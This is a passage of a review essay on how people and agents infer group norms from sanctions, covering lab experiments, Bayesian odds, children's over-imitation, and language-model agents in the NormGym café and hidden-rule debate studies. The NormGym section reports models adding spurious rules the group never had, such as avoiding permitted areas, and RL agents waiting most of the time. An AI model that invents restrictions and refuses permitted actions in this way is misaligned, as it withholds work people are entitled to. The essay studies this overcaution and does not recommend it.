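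A punisher's self-interest can make the punished act look more acceptable. A model that treats selfish punishments as merely uninformative would not predict this. Some players may have seen the exclusive project as fair retaliation against a selfish principal. The two versions also differed in whether the principal would have to pay, which may explain part of the result. In *The motive matters*, the paper's 2024 published version, Nosenzo and colleagues report that punishment is a somewhat weaker signal of the norm when it costs the punisher less. The principal also threatened the fee in advance, so the results may not fully apply to someone who sees a punishment after the offence.

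The form of a punishment can also affect what people think of the punisher. *Evaluation of third-party punishment depends on its type and severity* (Seubert and Böckler, 2025) used everyday stories about people with no formal authority. In one, a handball player takes a teammate's headphones, and another player responds by tearing off the offender's keychain, grabbing the offender's arm or giving them the cold shoulder. Across two experiments with 48 and 50 participants, people preferred milder punishments, punishments of the same type as the offence, and psychological punishments such as the cold shoulder. A punisher whose response seems not to fit may therefore lose respect even when everyone agrees that the offence was wrong.

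### Punishment as news that people are misbehaving

An observer who learns of a sanction without seeing the offence may also conclude that offences are common. *Sanctions that Signal* (Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele, 2011) tested this with 243 people in Siena, using a two-player game that depended on trust. Each player chose an effort between 110 and 170 and earned the lower of the two efforts, minus 0.85 times their own. Raising one's effort by a point therefore increased a player's expected earnings only if the partner was at least 85% likely to be putting in more.

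The pair played twice without seeing each other's choices. In some groups, the experimenters introduced a sanction for the second round. Each player lost half a point for every point their effort fell below 170, which lowered the threshold from 85% to 35%. In other groups, a third player who had seen the first round decided whether to introduce the same sanction. That player earned more when the lower of the pair's two efforts was higher, but had to pay a small amount to introduce the sanction.

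Effort rose when the experimenters imposed the sanction. When the third player chose it, players who had put in little effort in the first round reacted in much the same way. But players who had put in fairly high effort raised it less than under an imposed sanction, and their reaction was statistically indistinguishable from that of players who faced no sanction. Galbiati and colleagues explain that someone who has made an effort will assume the sanction is a response to a lazy partner and expect the partner to be lazy again. In the 2013 journal version, they claim only that this signal significantly reduces the effect of the sanction, which is a safer claim given the small samples.

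The players were probably wrong to read the sanction this way. Third players chose it in 29 of 49 groups, and the lowest effort in those groups averaged 135, against 138 in the others. The researchers found no evidence that the choice depended on effort. With so few groups they might have missed a weak connection, but players could learn very little about their partners from a sanction.

This seems to conflict with the experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which punishment by a third party made selfishness seem less common than punishment by a victim did. But the students in those experiments already knew about the selfish act, so the punishment could not reveal it. In Siena, the sanction was the players' only clue to how their partner had behaved.

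What people conclude from a sanction also depends on who chose it. In an experiment by Tyran and Feld, which Galbiati and colleagues contrast with their own results, group members voted on a mild sanction. The vote showed that many members wanted to cooperate, and contributions rose more than when the experimenters imposed the sanction. People may learn what others expect from even a trivial penalty. Bregant and colleagues describe a study of Swiss cantons that repealed compulsory voting, where the fine had usually been about a dollar or less. Turnout fell by six to ten percent, although hardly anyone could have been voting just to avoid the fine.

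The inverse-planning model has no separate term for how common an act is. In the invented villages, the researchers described wrong acts as harmful and very rare, and harmless acts as common. The results therefore don't show what observers would conclude about an act that is harmful and common, such as speeding. Each new speeding fine is evidence of disapproval, but it also reminds observers that many people speed.

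## Why the same punishments fit many different rules

Even an observer who fully trusts a punisher can learn the wrong rule, because one act often breaks several possible rules and the punishment may not show which one it was for. Wynn and colleagues point out that online communities often enforce norms by removing or ignoring a post without explaining why. If a moderator deletes a rude post that also advertises a product, other members can't tell whether the group objects to rudeness or to advertising. An observer may also reason correctly from a wrong assumption about how people punish, and become certain of a rule that nobody holds.

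### Acts that break two rules at once

Suppose the colleague in the care home used the remote to change channels in the middle of a programme. The nurse's rebuke is equally consistent with a rule that staff must not touch the remote and a rule that nobody may change channels during a programme. With the rates that Cranefield and colleagues used, the rebuke raises the odds of each rule against "no norm" from 0.5 to 49. If another colleague gets the same rebuke for doing the same thing, both rise to about 4,800. The observer is now practically certain that some norm exists but has learned nothing about which one. Someone who began by thinking the wrong rule twice as likely as the right one will still think so after a hundred such rebukes.

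Only an act that breaks one rule but not the other can distinguish between them. If a staff member uses the remote to turn up the volume, a rebuke multiplies the odds of the rule about touching by 98 and leaves the odds of the other rule unchanged. Silence would be almost as useful, since it divides those odds by about 50. A resident who changes the channel during a programme breaks only the other rule, so the response to that act tests it separately.

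Some pairs of rules can't be told apart in the place where the observer learns them, because every action there breaks both rules or neither. In the diamond-shaped graph, this is true of the ban on stepping from *a* to *b* and the duty to step from *a* to *c*. An observer who only travels there doesn't need to know which rule holds. But if someone opens a third route from *a*, through a new node *e*, taking it breaks the duty but not the ban. An observer who learned the wrong rule will then either break a norm or avoid a permitted route.

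### Wrong guesses about how often people punish

The table shows how much the observer's assumptions about stray punishments and enforcement matter when somebody notices 99% of violations.

| Assumed chance of a stray punishment after any act | Assumed share of noticed violations punished | A sanction multiplies the odds by | An unpunished violation multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98 | 0.02 |
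| 20% | 99% | 5 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 20% | 21 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.80 |

In a bad-tempered workplace where one act in five draws a stray punishment, a newcomer may assume that the rate is only 1%. A single stray punishment then raises the newcomer's odds for a spurious norm from 0.5 to 49, when it should raise them only to about 2.5. This error is easy to correct if the newcomer also expects people to punish nearly every violation, because seeing the act go unpunished twice lowers the odds to about 0.02.

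A mistaken belief in a norm is much harder to correct if the newcomer expects people to punish only a fifth of the violations they notice. One punishment then multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 21, and it takes about 14 unpunished violations to cancel that increase. Suppose that no norm exists and the newcomer sees the act ten times, with a stray punishment after two of them. The odds rise from 0.5 to about 36. If the newcomer had known the true rate of stray punishments, the odds would have fallen to about 0.3.

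Watching for longer makes this worse. Under the newcomer's assumptions, the odds of the spurious norm tend to grow with further observations as long as the true rate of strays is above about 7%. This happens even though the newcomer does the arithmetic correctly and takes unpunished acts into account.

Expecting too much enforcement leads to the opposite error. In a lax group that punishes only a fifth of the violations it notices, most violations of a genuine norm go unpunished. An observer who expects near-perfect enforcement divides the odds that the norm exists by 50 each time this happens, and soon dismisses it.

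Estimating the rates from experience is difficult because the observer can't count stray punishments without knowing which punished acts were innocent, and that requires already knowing the norms. Cranefield and colleagues suggest using trust to get round this. The observer could discount signals from an agent that often accuses trustworthy agents of misbehaving, and give more weight to signals against agents with a poor reputation. They have not tested this, and the observer would need a way to judge trustworthiness that doesn't depend on the norm it is trying to infer.

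### How far a rule reaches

Even an observer who knows what the nurse objected to may not know how far the objection extends. The rule might forbid only changing channels, or it might forbid anything that disturbs the residents. It might also make staff responsible for an outcome, so that a worker who does nothing while a visitor switches off the television is also at fault.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that people use the size principle to choose among rules that fit the same examples. Psychologists also use this principle to explain how children learn the meanings of words. If one rule covers only some of the cases another covers, the narrower rule is more probable, other things being equal. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with dice. A friend has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random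 without saying which, and rolls it 12 times. Every roll comes up below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely as the ten-sided one to produce that exact sequence.

For rules, the probability of seeing *n* particular violations is

*p*(examples | rule) = (1 / size of the rule)ⁿ,

where the size is the number of possible violations that the rule covers. Suppose that channel changes make up a fifth of all the disturbances in the common room. If the nurse objected to every kind of disturbance, four rebukes in a row about channels would be a considerable coincidence. They are 5⁴, or 625, times as probable if the rule covers only channels.

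This calculation assumes that the examples are a random sample of everything the rule forbids, but punishments seldom are. If the nurse always sits beside the television, four rebukes about channels are almost as likely under the wider rule as under the narrower one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An observer who overlooks this mistakes the cases where people enforce the rule for all the cases it covers. For example, someone who sees a guard stop only teenagers may conclude that adults are exempt.

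Nichols and colleagues use the principle to explain why people often assume a rule forbids doing something but not allowing it to happen. A child's own broken promises are a subset of all broken promises, so when adults correct children only for their own, the narrower rule fits those corrections better than a duty to prevent anyone from breaking a promise. May objects that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts and unanswered emails, so a theory of moral learning must also explain how people learn wider rules.

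Part of the answer may be that people expect new rules to resemble ones they already know. In an earlier experiment by Nichols and colleagues, a single example of someone deliberately causing an outcome was enough for participants to infer a rule against causing it but not against allowing it. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) showed that experience can change this reading. Participants who had just learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing it than those who had learned three rules against causing one. Three such rules had more effect than one. In another of their studies, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too. A newcomer whose last employer blamed staff for every accident may therefore interpret the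 nurse's rebuke more broadly than a colleague from an easygoing workplace would.

### Whom a rule applies to

Rules also differ in whom they bind or protect. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. To find out how people infer such limits, they showed 480 adults an island of about 100 cartoon inhabitants. In most versions, the inhabitants belonged to two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, and about 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video labelled four ribbon-wearers from the same group "against the rule". Participants then judged whether others were breaking the rule.

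The examples were deliberately ambiguous. If all four offenders are Hibbles in ribbons, the rule may concern ribbons in general or only ribbons on Hibbles. By the size principle, the narrower rule should gain more support when Hibbles are a small minority, because four random offenders under the wider rule would then be unlikely to all be Hibbles. The table compares adults with a learner who follows the formula and starts with no preference between the rules. The last column gives the starting odds in favour of the wider rule that would make this learner match the adults.

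| Share of islanders in the sampled group | Formula: rule covers the other group | Adults: rule covers the other group | Starting odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 2 to 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | 2 to 1 |

Adults responded to the proportions in the direction the principle predicts, but extended the rule much more readily than the formula implies. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a preference for wide rules. A 2-to-1 preference would explain the bottom two rows, but no single preference would explain all four.

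Adults may also have given the four examples less weight than the formula does. On the three islands with two groups, their averages nearly match those of a learner who starts with no preference between wide and narrow rules and counts the four examples together as only about 0.6 of one random example. Giving the examples so little weight would make sense if adults suspected that the video showed only one group by chance. But it doesn't explain the 70% on the island with a single group, so adults probably also have some preference for wide rules.

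Participants also judged a visitor to the island who wore a ribbon. When the offenders came from a 20% minority, adults applied the rule to the visitor 42% of the time and to members of the other group 28% of the time. Whether the rule covered only the offenders' group or everyone, it should have treated the visitor and the other group alike. Perhaps participants noticed that the other group's ribbons were left alone in the video and took this as permission, but had no such evidence about the visitor.

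Partington and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 children aged five to eight, using the islands where the sampled group made up 20% or 80% of the population. The seven- and eight-year-olds responded much as adults did. They applied the rule to everyone in 24% of usable trials when the offenders came from the minority and in 55% when they came from the majority. For five- and six-year-olds, the figures were 62% and 58%, so they mostly assumed the rule applied to everyone, whatever the proportions.

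All of these participants knew that there was a rule, and a narrator told them which acts broke it. People who see a real punishment usually have to work out for themselves whether there is a rule and which acts break it.

### Children who infer rules without any punishment

Schmidt and colleagues reported in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016) that three-year-olds inferred a norm after watching an adult whose words and behaviour gave no hint of one. When others later acted differently, the children objected. According to Hardecker and colleagues (2023), children react this way even when the adult has obviously made up the action on the spot with objects from a rubbish bag. Earlier, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) had found that three-year-olds relied on whether the adult treated the action as familiar or seemed to be inventing it. The later findings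 suggest that children can infer a norm without that cue.

Adults can also infer a norm from very little evidence. *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* (2026) found that after seeing how one group member behaved, participants thought a matching norm was more likely than not, as long as they saw nobody deviate from it. Language models, too, may adopt rules without good evidence. Li and colleagues found that the models in NormGym often ended up with rules that the hidden norm neither stated nor implied.

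Children also copy actions that neither the task nor any norm requires, which psychologists call over-imitation. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe the usual experiment, in which an adult performs two actions to get a reward, though only one is necessary. Most children then perform both. If a puppet leaves out the unnecessary action, children often criticise it without prompting. Keupp and colleagues take this to mean that children see the whole sequence as the way everyone should do the task.

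Keupp and others have found that children copy useless actions less when copying means giving something up, although they may still give up a lot if they think the action itself is the point.

Disagreement can also stop children from inferring a norm. Schmidt and colleagues (2016) had 96 three-year-olds agree with puppets on arbitrary rules, such as those of a game. The children enforced a rule only against puppets that had agreed to it. If anyone dissented while the group was deciding, the children did not treat the rule as binding on anyone, even when 90% were in favour. By middle childhood, children limit norms by place. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025) reports that children quickly learned how kindly people behaved in an unfamiliar setting and extended this to behaviour they had not seen there, but did not apply it elsewhere.

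The protests may not reveal a belief in a norm. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) offers a simpler explanation, that the puppet surprises the children and they respond with forceful words they have learned from adults. The experiment with agreements doesn't rule this out. A puppet that breaks a rule it agreed to is more surprising than one that objected from the start, so surprise would also lead children to protest only against the puppet that had agreed. If this explanation is right, three-year-olds infer fewer norms than the experiments suggest. It is less able to explain why children sometimes say that an action is wrong for everyone, since surprise at one puppet's behaviour implies nothing about anyone else's.

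### When it pays to assume a rule

A person may sensibly obey a rule that probably doesn't exist. Let *q* be the probability that the rule exists, *r* the enforcement rate, *L* the loss from being punished and *k* the cost of obeying. Considering only the risk of punishment, it pays to obey when

*q* × *r* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose that an agent loses 1 point by obeying a rule, and that people punish every violation. If a punishment takes away 3 points, as in the earlier NormGym example, a newcomer should obey any rule that has more than a one-in-three chance of existing. If it takes away 50 points, the threshold falls to 2%. If people punish only 20% of violations, the threshold for the 50-point punishment rises to 10%, and the 3-point punishment is never enough reason by itself to obey.

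So a newcomer who avoids the remote after one sharp word may have judged the evidence correctly and still chosen to be careful. Caution can also help with confounded rules. If the nurse's rebuke fits two rules that are both easy to follow, the newcomer can follow both until a later case distinguishes them.

The argument is much weaker as a defence of enforcing a doubtful rule. A child who scolds a puppet for skipping a useless step doesn't avoid any punishment by doing so, and if the rule is spurious, the scolding is itself a stray punishment that other onlookers may learn from.

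Caution also rules out more permitted actions as the suspected rules multiply. Oren and Meneguzzi's observer suspected so many that it rejected every permitted journey. Caution doesn't help if the real norm isn't among the suspected ones. Cranefield and colleagues' learner obeyed even unlikely candidates and still often broke a norm. People may avoid the worst of these problems because, as May discusses in his review, they tend to assume that an action is permitted unless they know of a rule against it.

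A newcomer who avoids the remote out of caution also never learns that the nurse doesn't mind. Each colleague who does the same removes another chance for the staff to see a channel change go unpunished and correct their mistake. The next person to join the staff sees that nobody touches the remote, and may reasonably take that as evidence of a ban.

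## How language-model agents misread a group's norms

Two studies from 2026 use arbitrary rules to test whether language models can learn a group's norms from its behaviour and sanctions. In NormGym, Li and colleagues send a newcomer into a simulated café where a red cross marks anyone who breaks a hidden norm. Wynn and colleagues have a newcomer join a debate whose members stop sharing their reasoning with it when it breaks the group's norms. The best models learned many of these norms, but they made little use of what happened to other agents and often added rules the group did not have.

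### Two hundred steps in a simulated café

NormGym has 50 norms of four kinds. Access norms limit where agents may go, for example by closing one exit. Procedure norms limit how or when agents may move, for example by allowing movement only on even-numbered turns. Coordination norms set the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a bend or a zigzag. Allocation norms divide doors, seats and zones among agents, for example by requiring those in orange shirts to leave on the left.

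The newcomer spends 200 steps among five to nine other agents, at least one of which ignores the norm. At each step, the model receives a picture of the café and a text description, chooses a move, and writes down its best guess at the norm with a confidence between 0 and 1. It then does new errands, such as ordering at the counter and leaving, using its last guess, which it can no longer revise. Li and colleagues designed these errands so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. The newcomer achieves joint success if it finishes both parts of the errand without breaking the norm.

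The table gives joint success rates in percent. The last column covers floor plans the newcomer had not seen, and the others cover the café where it learned the norm.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | New floor plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
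| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human on each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

Four smaller models succeeded in at most 3.3% of the café errands. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when the researchers gave it the norm, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. The gap between the top two models is less certain, because each model had only one chance to learn each norm.

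The human figures show that people can learn these norms, but not how well people usually do. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a sample of 25, or four people per norm, and Li and colleagues report only the best result for each norm. If every participant had a 41% chance of mastering a norm and otherwise failed completely, the best of four would succeed about 88% of the time, even though the average person would have done worse than Claude Opus 5.

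### Rules that the café did not have

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the rules in each model's final guess. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules. Of its rules, 43% were spurious, and another 29% only repeated its instructions, such as to avoid collisions. In one run, where the norm was that the queue must bend to the left, it described the queue correctly but added rules that agents had to leave by a particular route and keep out of several areas near the queue and the doors. GPT-5.6 Sol listed fewer rules, and 34% of them were at least partly correct.

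Claude Opus 5 could still achieve the highest success rate because joint success does not penalise needless caution. A newcomer that keeps out of a permitted area only has to walk a little further. It can still succeed as long as the rules it imagines leave some way to finish the errand, and Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the errand goals in the café.

An agent that cannot work out what is forbidden may also become too cautious to get much done. The reinforcement learners that Li and colleagues trained from scratch completed nearly all their errands in the café when there was no penalty for violations or collisions. In the main experiment, they earned 10 points for each completed part of an errand and lost 20 for a violation and 5 for a collision. With this scoring, they completed few errands and spent about 55% of their steps waiting.

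### What newcomers learned from other agents

At every step, GPT-5.6 Sol also scored how close each model's guess was to the true norm. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of these scores. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions. Guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after another agent's violation, and hardly at all after other agents complied.

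In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed at step 40 that nobody may move within six squares of an agent in a different-coloured shirt. Other agents made 173 such moves over the next 56 steps without being punished, but the model kept its belief until step 96, when it was punished for one of its own moves. Since NormGym punishes every violation, a single unpunished move should have been enough to rule out the belief. Even an observer who assumed that only one violation in fifty is punished should have divided the odds of such a rule by about 33 after seeing 173 unpunished moves.

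A perfect learner would also learn somewhat more from its own violations than from other agents'. A model that acts on its current guess about the norms will mostly be sanctioned when that guess is wrong, so its own violations give it a reason to revise the guess. Other agents' violations will often fit what it already believes. Compliant moves are so common that the average one carries little information.

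The prompts also made a model's own violations much easier to use as evidence than other agents' violations. When the model broke the norm, the prompt included a sentence about it. The record of the model's last ten steps noted the sanction, and a separate list kept up to five older ones. When another agent broke the norm, a red cross appeared in the picture for one step. The model had no later record of the cross unless it had mentioned it in its reasoning or its guess. Human participants reported relying mainly on watching others or on both kinds of evidence, so people could learn from the crosses. But the experiment doesn't show how much better the models would have done with a written record of everyone's sanctions.

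Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, had six models each join 1,000 short simulated group chats. The other members followed a hidden norm, such as answering bad news with a dark joke, and reacted when the model broke it. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or otherwise backed down in 84.3% of the chats where other members sanctioned it, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79.7%, and the other four models in 57.6% to 71.9%. Models backed down after 80.4% of direct criticisms but only 61.4% of mocking replies. However, an apology does not show that the model knows what it did wrong.

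Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also seemed to learn from other members' compliance. The more often members had demonstrated the norm before one of these models first broke it, the less often the model broke it afterwards. The correlation was −0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7, −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and close to zero for the other four models. Such a correlation can arise without any learning, because a model whose usual behavior already fits a norm will break it late, after many demonstrations, and seldom break it again. But that should also apply to the other four models, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

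Models can also rely too much on other agents. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) had groups of ten agents choose repeatedly among 25 options with different average payoffs. Before choosing, an agent could look at what one of the others had just picked and earned. A simple algorithm earned more when it could do this, but three language models showed no clear gain. Relative to the amount of text it generated, GPT-OSS-20B earned only about half as much as it did when working alone. In 93.2% of comparable cases, the option its agents copied was better than any they had found themselves, but they then stopped trying other options, so the group explored less. The experiment didn't involve norms, but it suggests that the models' difficulty is in judging how much weight to give other agents' experience, since they gave it too little in the café and too much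 here.

### What fine-tuning changed

Li and colleagues tried to improve how a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, learns norms by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task. They divided the 50 norms into 33 for training and 17 for testing, and trained a separate version for each of the four kinds of norm. The model saw a history of agents' actions and the sanctions that followed, and earned a reward for a correct answer. Depending on the version, it had to pick the norm from a list, choose a move that the norm allowed, or judge whether another agent's move would break the norm. A fourth version practised both choosing and judging moves.

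| Training | Accuracy on the training task, before and after | Joint success with new norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% |
| Picking the norm | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choosing a move | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judging others' moves | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choosing and judging | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model clearly learned the exercises, and what it learned carried over to norms it had not trained on, but it mostly failed to use this knowledge over a full 200 steps in the café. There were 17 norms with three errands each, so 13.7% is seven successes out of 51, and 2.0% is one. After training, the model's guesses still hardly changed when it saw other agents comply or receive sanctions.

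One likely reason is that the exercises gave the model the relevant history and a specific question, whereas in the café it had to notice the evidence as it appeared and connect it with a guess made many steps earlier. The comparison between exercises is also uneven, because the version that only judged moves started from the original model, while the others had first trained on recordings of successful runs. Its 0.0% therefore doesn't show that learning to judge others is useless, and adding judgement to move-choosing gave the best result. Li and colleagues ran these experiments only on this small model, which had no joint successes before training, so a stronger model might gain more.

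### A debate with a hidden rule

In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, the newcomer has a different reason to learn the norm. Its answers are more accurate when it can read the reasoning of two established members. The newcomer is a small model, Gemma 3 4B, that answers difficult multiple-choice questions and may discuss each one with the members over several rounds. The members share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed their hidden norm, and otherwise answer "No response." The 48 norms include adding a lightning-bolt emoji, using the word "true" exactly twice, and writing "plok" in place of "therefore". The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often over the 50 questions.

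In the simplest version, the newcomer has a record of its last ten discussions and nothing else to help it. It rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before sending it. They tried four designs:

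- Direct Edit receives transcripts of the members' discussions and makes the draft resemble them.
- Infer + Edit first writes a one- or two-sentence description of the norm, then edits the draft to fit it.
- The Contrastive module compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that drew sanctions and looks for the simplest rule that separates them.
- The Theory of Mind module keeps a guess at the norm and a list of what it is unsure about. It estimates what each member believes the norm is and how strongly that member enforces it, then revises its guess.

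Direct Edit did best, following the norm about 61% of the time on average. The model behind the module mattered at least as much as the module's design. Infer + Edit followed the norm 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B.

Some failures probably had little to do with inferring the norm. The modules did well on norms requiring symbols or fixed phrases, but followed those requiring an exact number of words or paragraphs only 17% of the time. A model may correctly infer that it must use a word exactly twice and still miscount. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a norm of starting with the invented word "gramblix" in 62% of cases, but followed the same norm with "zorbax" in only 1.6%. NormGym separates learning a norm from following it by also giving a model the rule outright, but the debate experiment has no such comparison.

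The prompts may also account for some of the results. The newcomer with only a memory was told to restart the conversation if others refused to engage, but not that a norm might be the reason. The prompts for three of the modules mentioned a hidden norm or criterion, so part of those modules' advantage may come from that hint. The Contrastive module's editing prompt required plain text with no special characters, although many of the norms called for a symbol or an emoji. This conflict may explain some of the norms that the module never followed.

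*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tests how much a hint helps language models follow a group's hidden norm. Eight models each read 38 group chats whose members followed such a norm, then wrote the next message. Nobody in these chats received a sanction. Without a hint, the models followed the norm in 33.2% of chats on average. When the prompt mentioned that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant, the average rose to 46.1%. Claude Fable 5 improved from 47.4% to 81.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 36.8% to 84.2%. GPT-5.5 hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse.

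These are large gains for two models, although 38 chats is a small sample. Gemini's gain may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had discarded chats in which an earlier Gemini model followed the norm without seeing any examples, and they used Gemini 3.1 Pro itself as the judge. The results show that some models can use other people's compliance once they know to look for a norm. The test doesn't establish whether the models can tell a norm from a habit, since a model that copied everything about the members' messages would also have passed.

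### Copying habits that nobody enforces

To test whether agents could distinguish norms from habits, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that the group did not enforce. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but members also habitually used stars, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". A newcomer that ignored the stars would lose nothing. The Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt as required in every message, but treated the three habits as required too. In another debate, where the norm was to include a star, the Contrastive module left out the star and treated "velmish" as required.

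Combinations of module and model that followed the norm better also tended to copy the habits more. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which give more weight to sanctions, copied somewhat less but still often. Many combinations copied a habit more often than they followed the norm. This comparison exaggerates how dominant copying was, because a message counted as copying if it contained any of the habits. A newcomer that used each of three habits in 40% of its messages, independently of the others, would use at least one in 78% of them.

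Many children copy useless actions too, but they do so less when copying has a downside. Wynn and colleagues tested whether the same was true of models by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving members wordy habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, whereas a selective learner should have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm.

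Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying indiscriminately. They infer this from the scores, which fell most for the combinations that had copied most before. This is plausible, but the sonnets may also have made the norm harder to find, since a lightning bolt is easier to miss in a long transcript full of verse. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could give the module the same transcripts with the norm stated outright. If it still wrote sonnets, failure to find the norm could not be the reason.

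### Why one study found copying and the other found little

Li and colleagues also tested whether imitation explained their results, and found little sign of it. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had never failed and gave all the other agents an extra habit that carried no sanction. The model still succeeded every time on six of them and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the two norms that closed an exit. In one of these cases, the habit was to pause after every move, and the model took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

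The results conflict less than they seem to, because the NormGym check could easily have missed copying. For access and allocation norms, the extra habit was to move one step and then wait one. A newcomer that copied this would take about twice as long, but it could often still finish its errand within the 100 steps allowed and count as a success. For procedure norms, the habit was to leave by the same door as everyone else, but the errands specified which door to use, and that instruction would usually conflict with copying. In the debate, by contrast, nothing discouraged a newcomer from adding a star, and the researchers counted every star it added.

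The check also covered only the best model-and-norm combinations. Once a model has a correct rule that explains every sanction, it has less reason to consider the other agents' habits. On the full set of 50 norms, the final guesses of both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 still contained spurious rules.

The newcomers also had different evidence in the two settings. In the café, they could see other agents break the norm and receive a red cross, while agents with a harmless habit received none. In the debate, the members always obeyed the norm, so the newcomer never saw one of them sanctioned. If both the lightning bolt and the star were missing from every message that drew "No response.", the sanctions fitted either rule. The newcomer could have ruled out the star by noticing that one member never used it and still got answers. But the Theory of Mind module received the members' messages together,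 without labels showing who wrote each one, so this evidence was hard to use.

Direct Edit's instructions didn't require it to separate norms from habits. It was told to make the draft "consistent with the communication patterns observed in the transcripts", and a member's habit of using stars is one of those patterns. Its copying therefore shows that it followed its instructions, and is poor evidence that the underlying model can't recognise a norm. This explanation doesn't apply to the Contrastive module, which was told to find the simplest rule that explained the sanctions.

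Model size may matter too. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that six very small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, tended to repeat an action they had just seen fail, because its wording was available to copy. In one family of models, the tendency to copy fell by nearly half from the smallest version to the largest. But size is unlikely to explain the copying in the debate, because the largest model behind the modules, Gemma 4 31B, was the best at following norms, and the combinations that followed norms best tended to copy the most habits.

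The differences in evidence and scoring are the more likely explanation, though nobody has tested them directly. No one appears to have published results on either test for models newer than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but researchers could run an experiment with the existing models. In the café, they could count how often GPT-5.6 Sol moves and waits in time with the other agents. In the debate, they could label each message with its author and let the newcomer see a member occasionally break the norm and receive "No response." If the newcomer then dropped the stars and kept the lightning bolt, the original copying would have come mostly from a lack of evidence.

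## How a learned norm drifts

An agent that has learned a norm correctly may not keep it. Drift can begin when enforcement works so well that violations disappear, or when enforcers start applying the norm to milder acts. It can also happen as each generation learns the norm from the one before.

### When punishment removes its own evidence

If the nurse's rebukes persuade everyone in the care home to leave the remote alone, new staff never see a rebuke and older staff get no reminders. This doesn't affect an observer like the one Cranefield and colleagues built, which keeps running odds that the rule exists, because those odds don't fall when nobody breaks the rule. A learner that keeps adjusting to recent events may forget the rule.

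Vinitsky and colleagues expected this problem in the Classifier Norm Model, in which each agent trains a classifier to predict punishments and earns a reward for punishing in line with its predictions. Once agents stop doing something because others punish them for it, the classifiers get no new examples of it. A neural network that trains only on new examples can lose what it learned from old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The team therefore stopped training each classifier after 50 million steps. The classifiers' predictions stayed fairly accurate for the rest of the run, so the group's enforcement probably didn't drift far, although the agents could still change whom they punished.

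To find out whether they needed to stop the training, the researchers ran the pollution game ten times with classifiers that never stopped learning. The group's reward rose sharply early on and then quickly decayed. They offer two possible explanations:

- Agents give up free-riding quickly, within the first 100 million steps, but still zap each other at random while exploring. If these random zaps don't die out fast enough, they mostly hit cooperative agents, and the classifier learns to recommend punishing cooperation.
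- The classifier forgets how to respond to the suppressed behaviour, so agents stop punishing it and it returns.

Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish which mechanism was responsible. The first mechanism is plausible because the classifier gives zaps and non-zaps equal weight in training. Suppose agents zap 20% of the free-riders within range and 1% of the cooperators. When half of the potential targets are free-riders, a perfectly trained classifier gives a cooperator a score of 0.08. When free-riders fall to 1% of potential targets, the score rises to 0.46, even though agents zap both groups at the same rates as before. If free-riders disappear, the score reaches 0.5, the level at which agents earn a reward for zapping.

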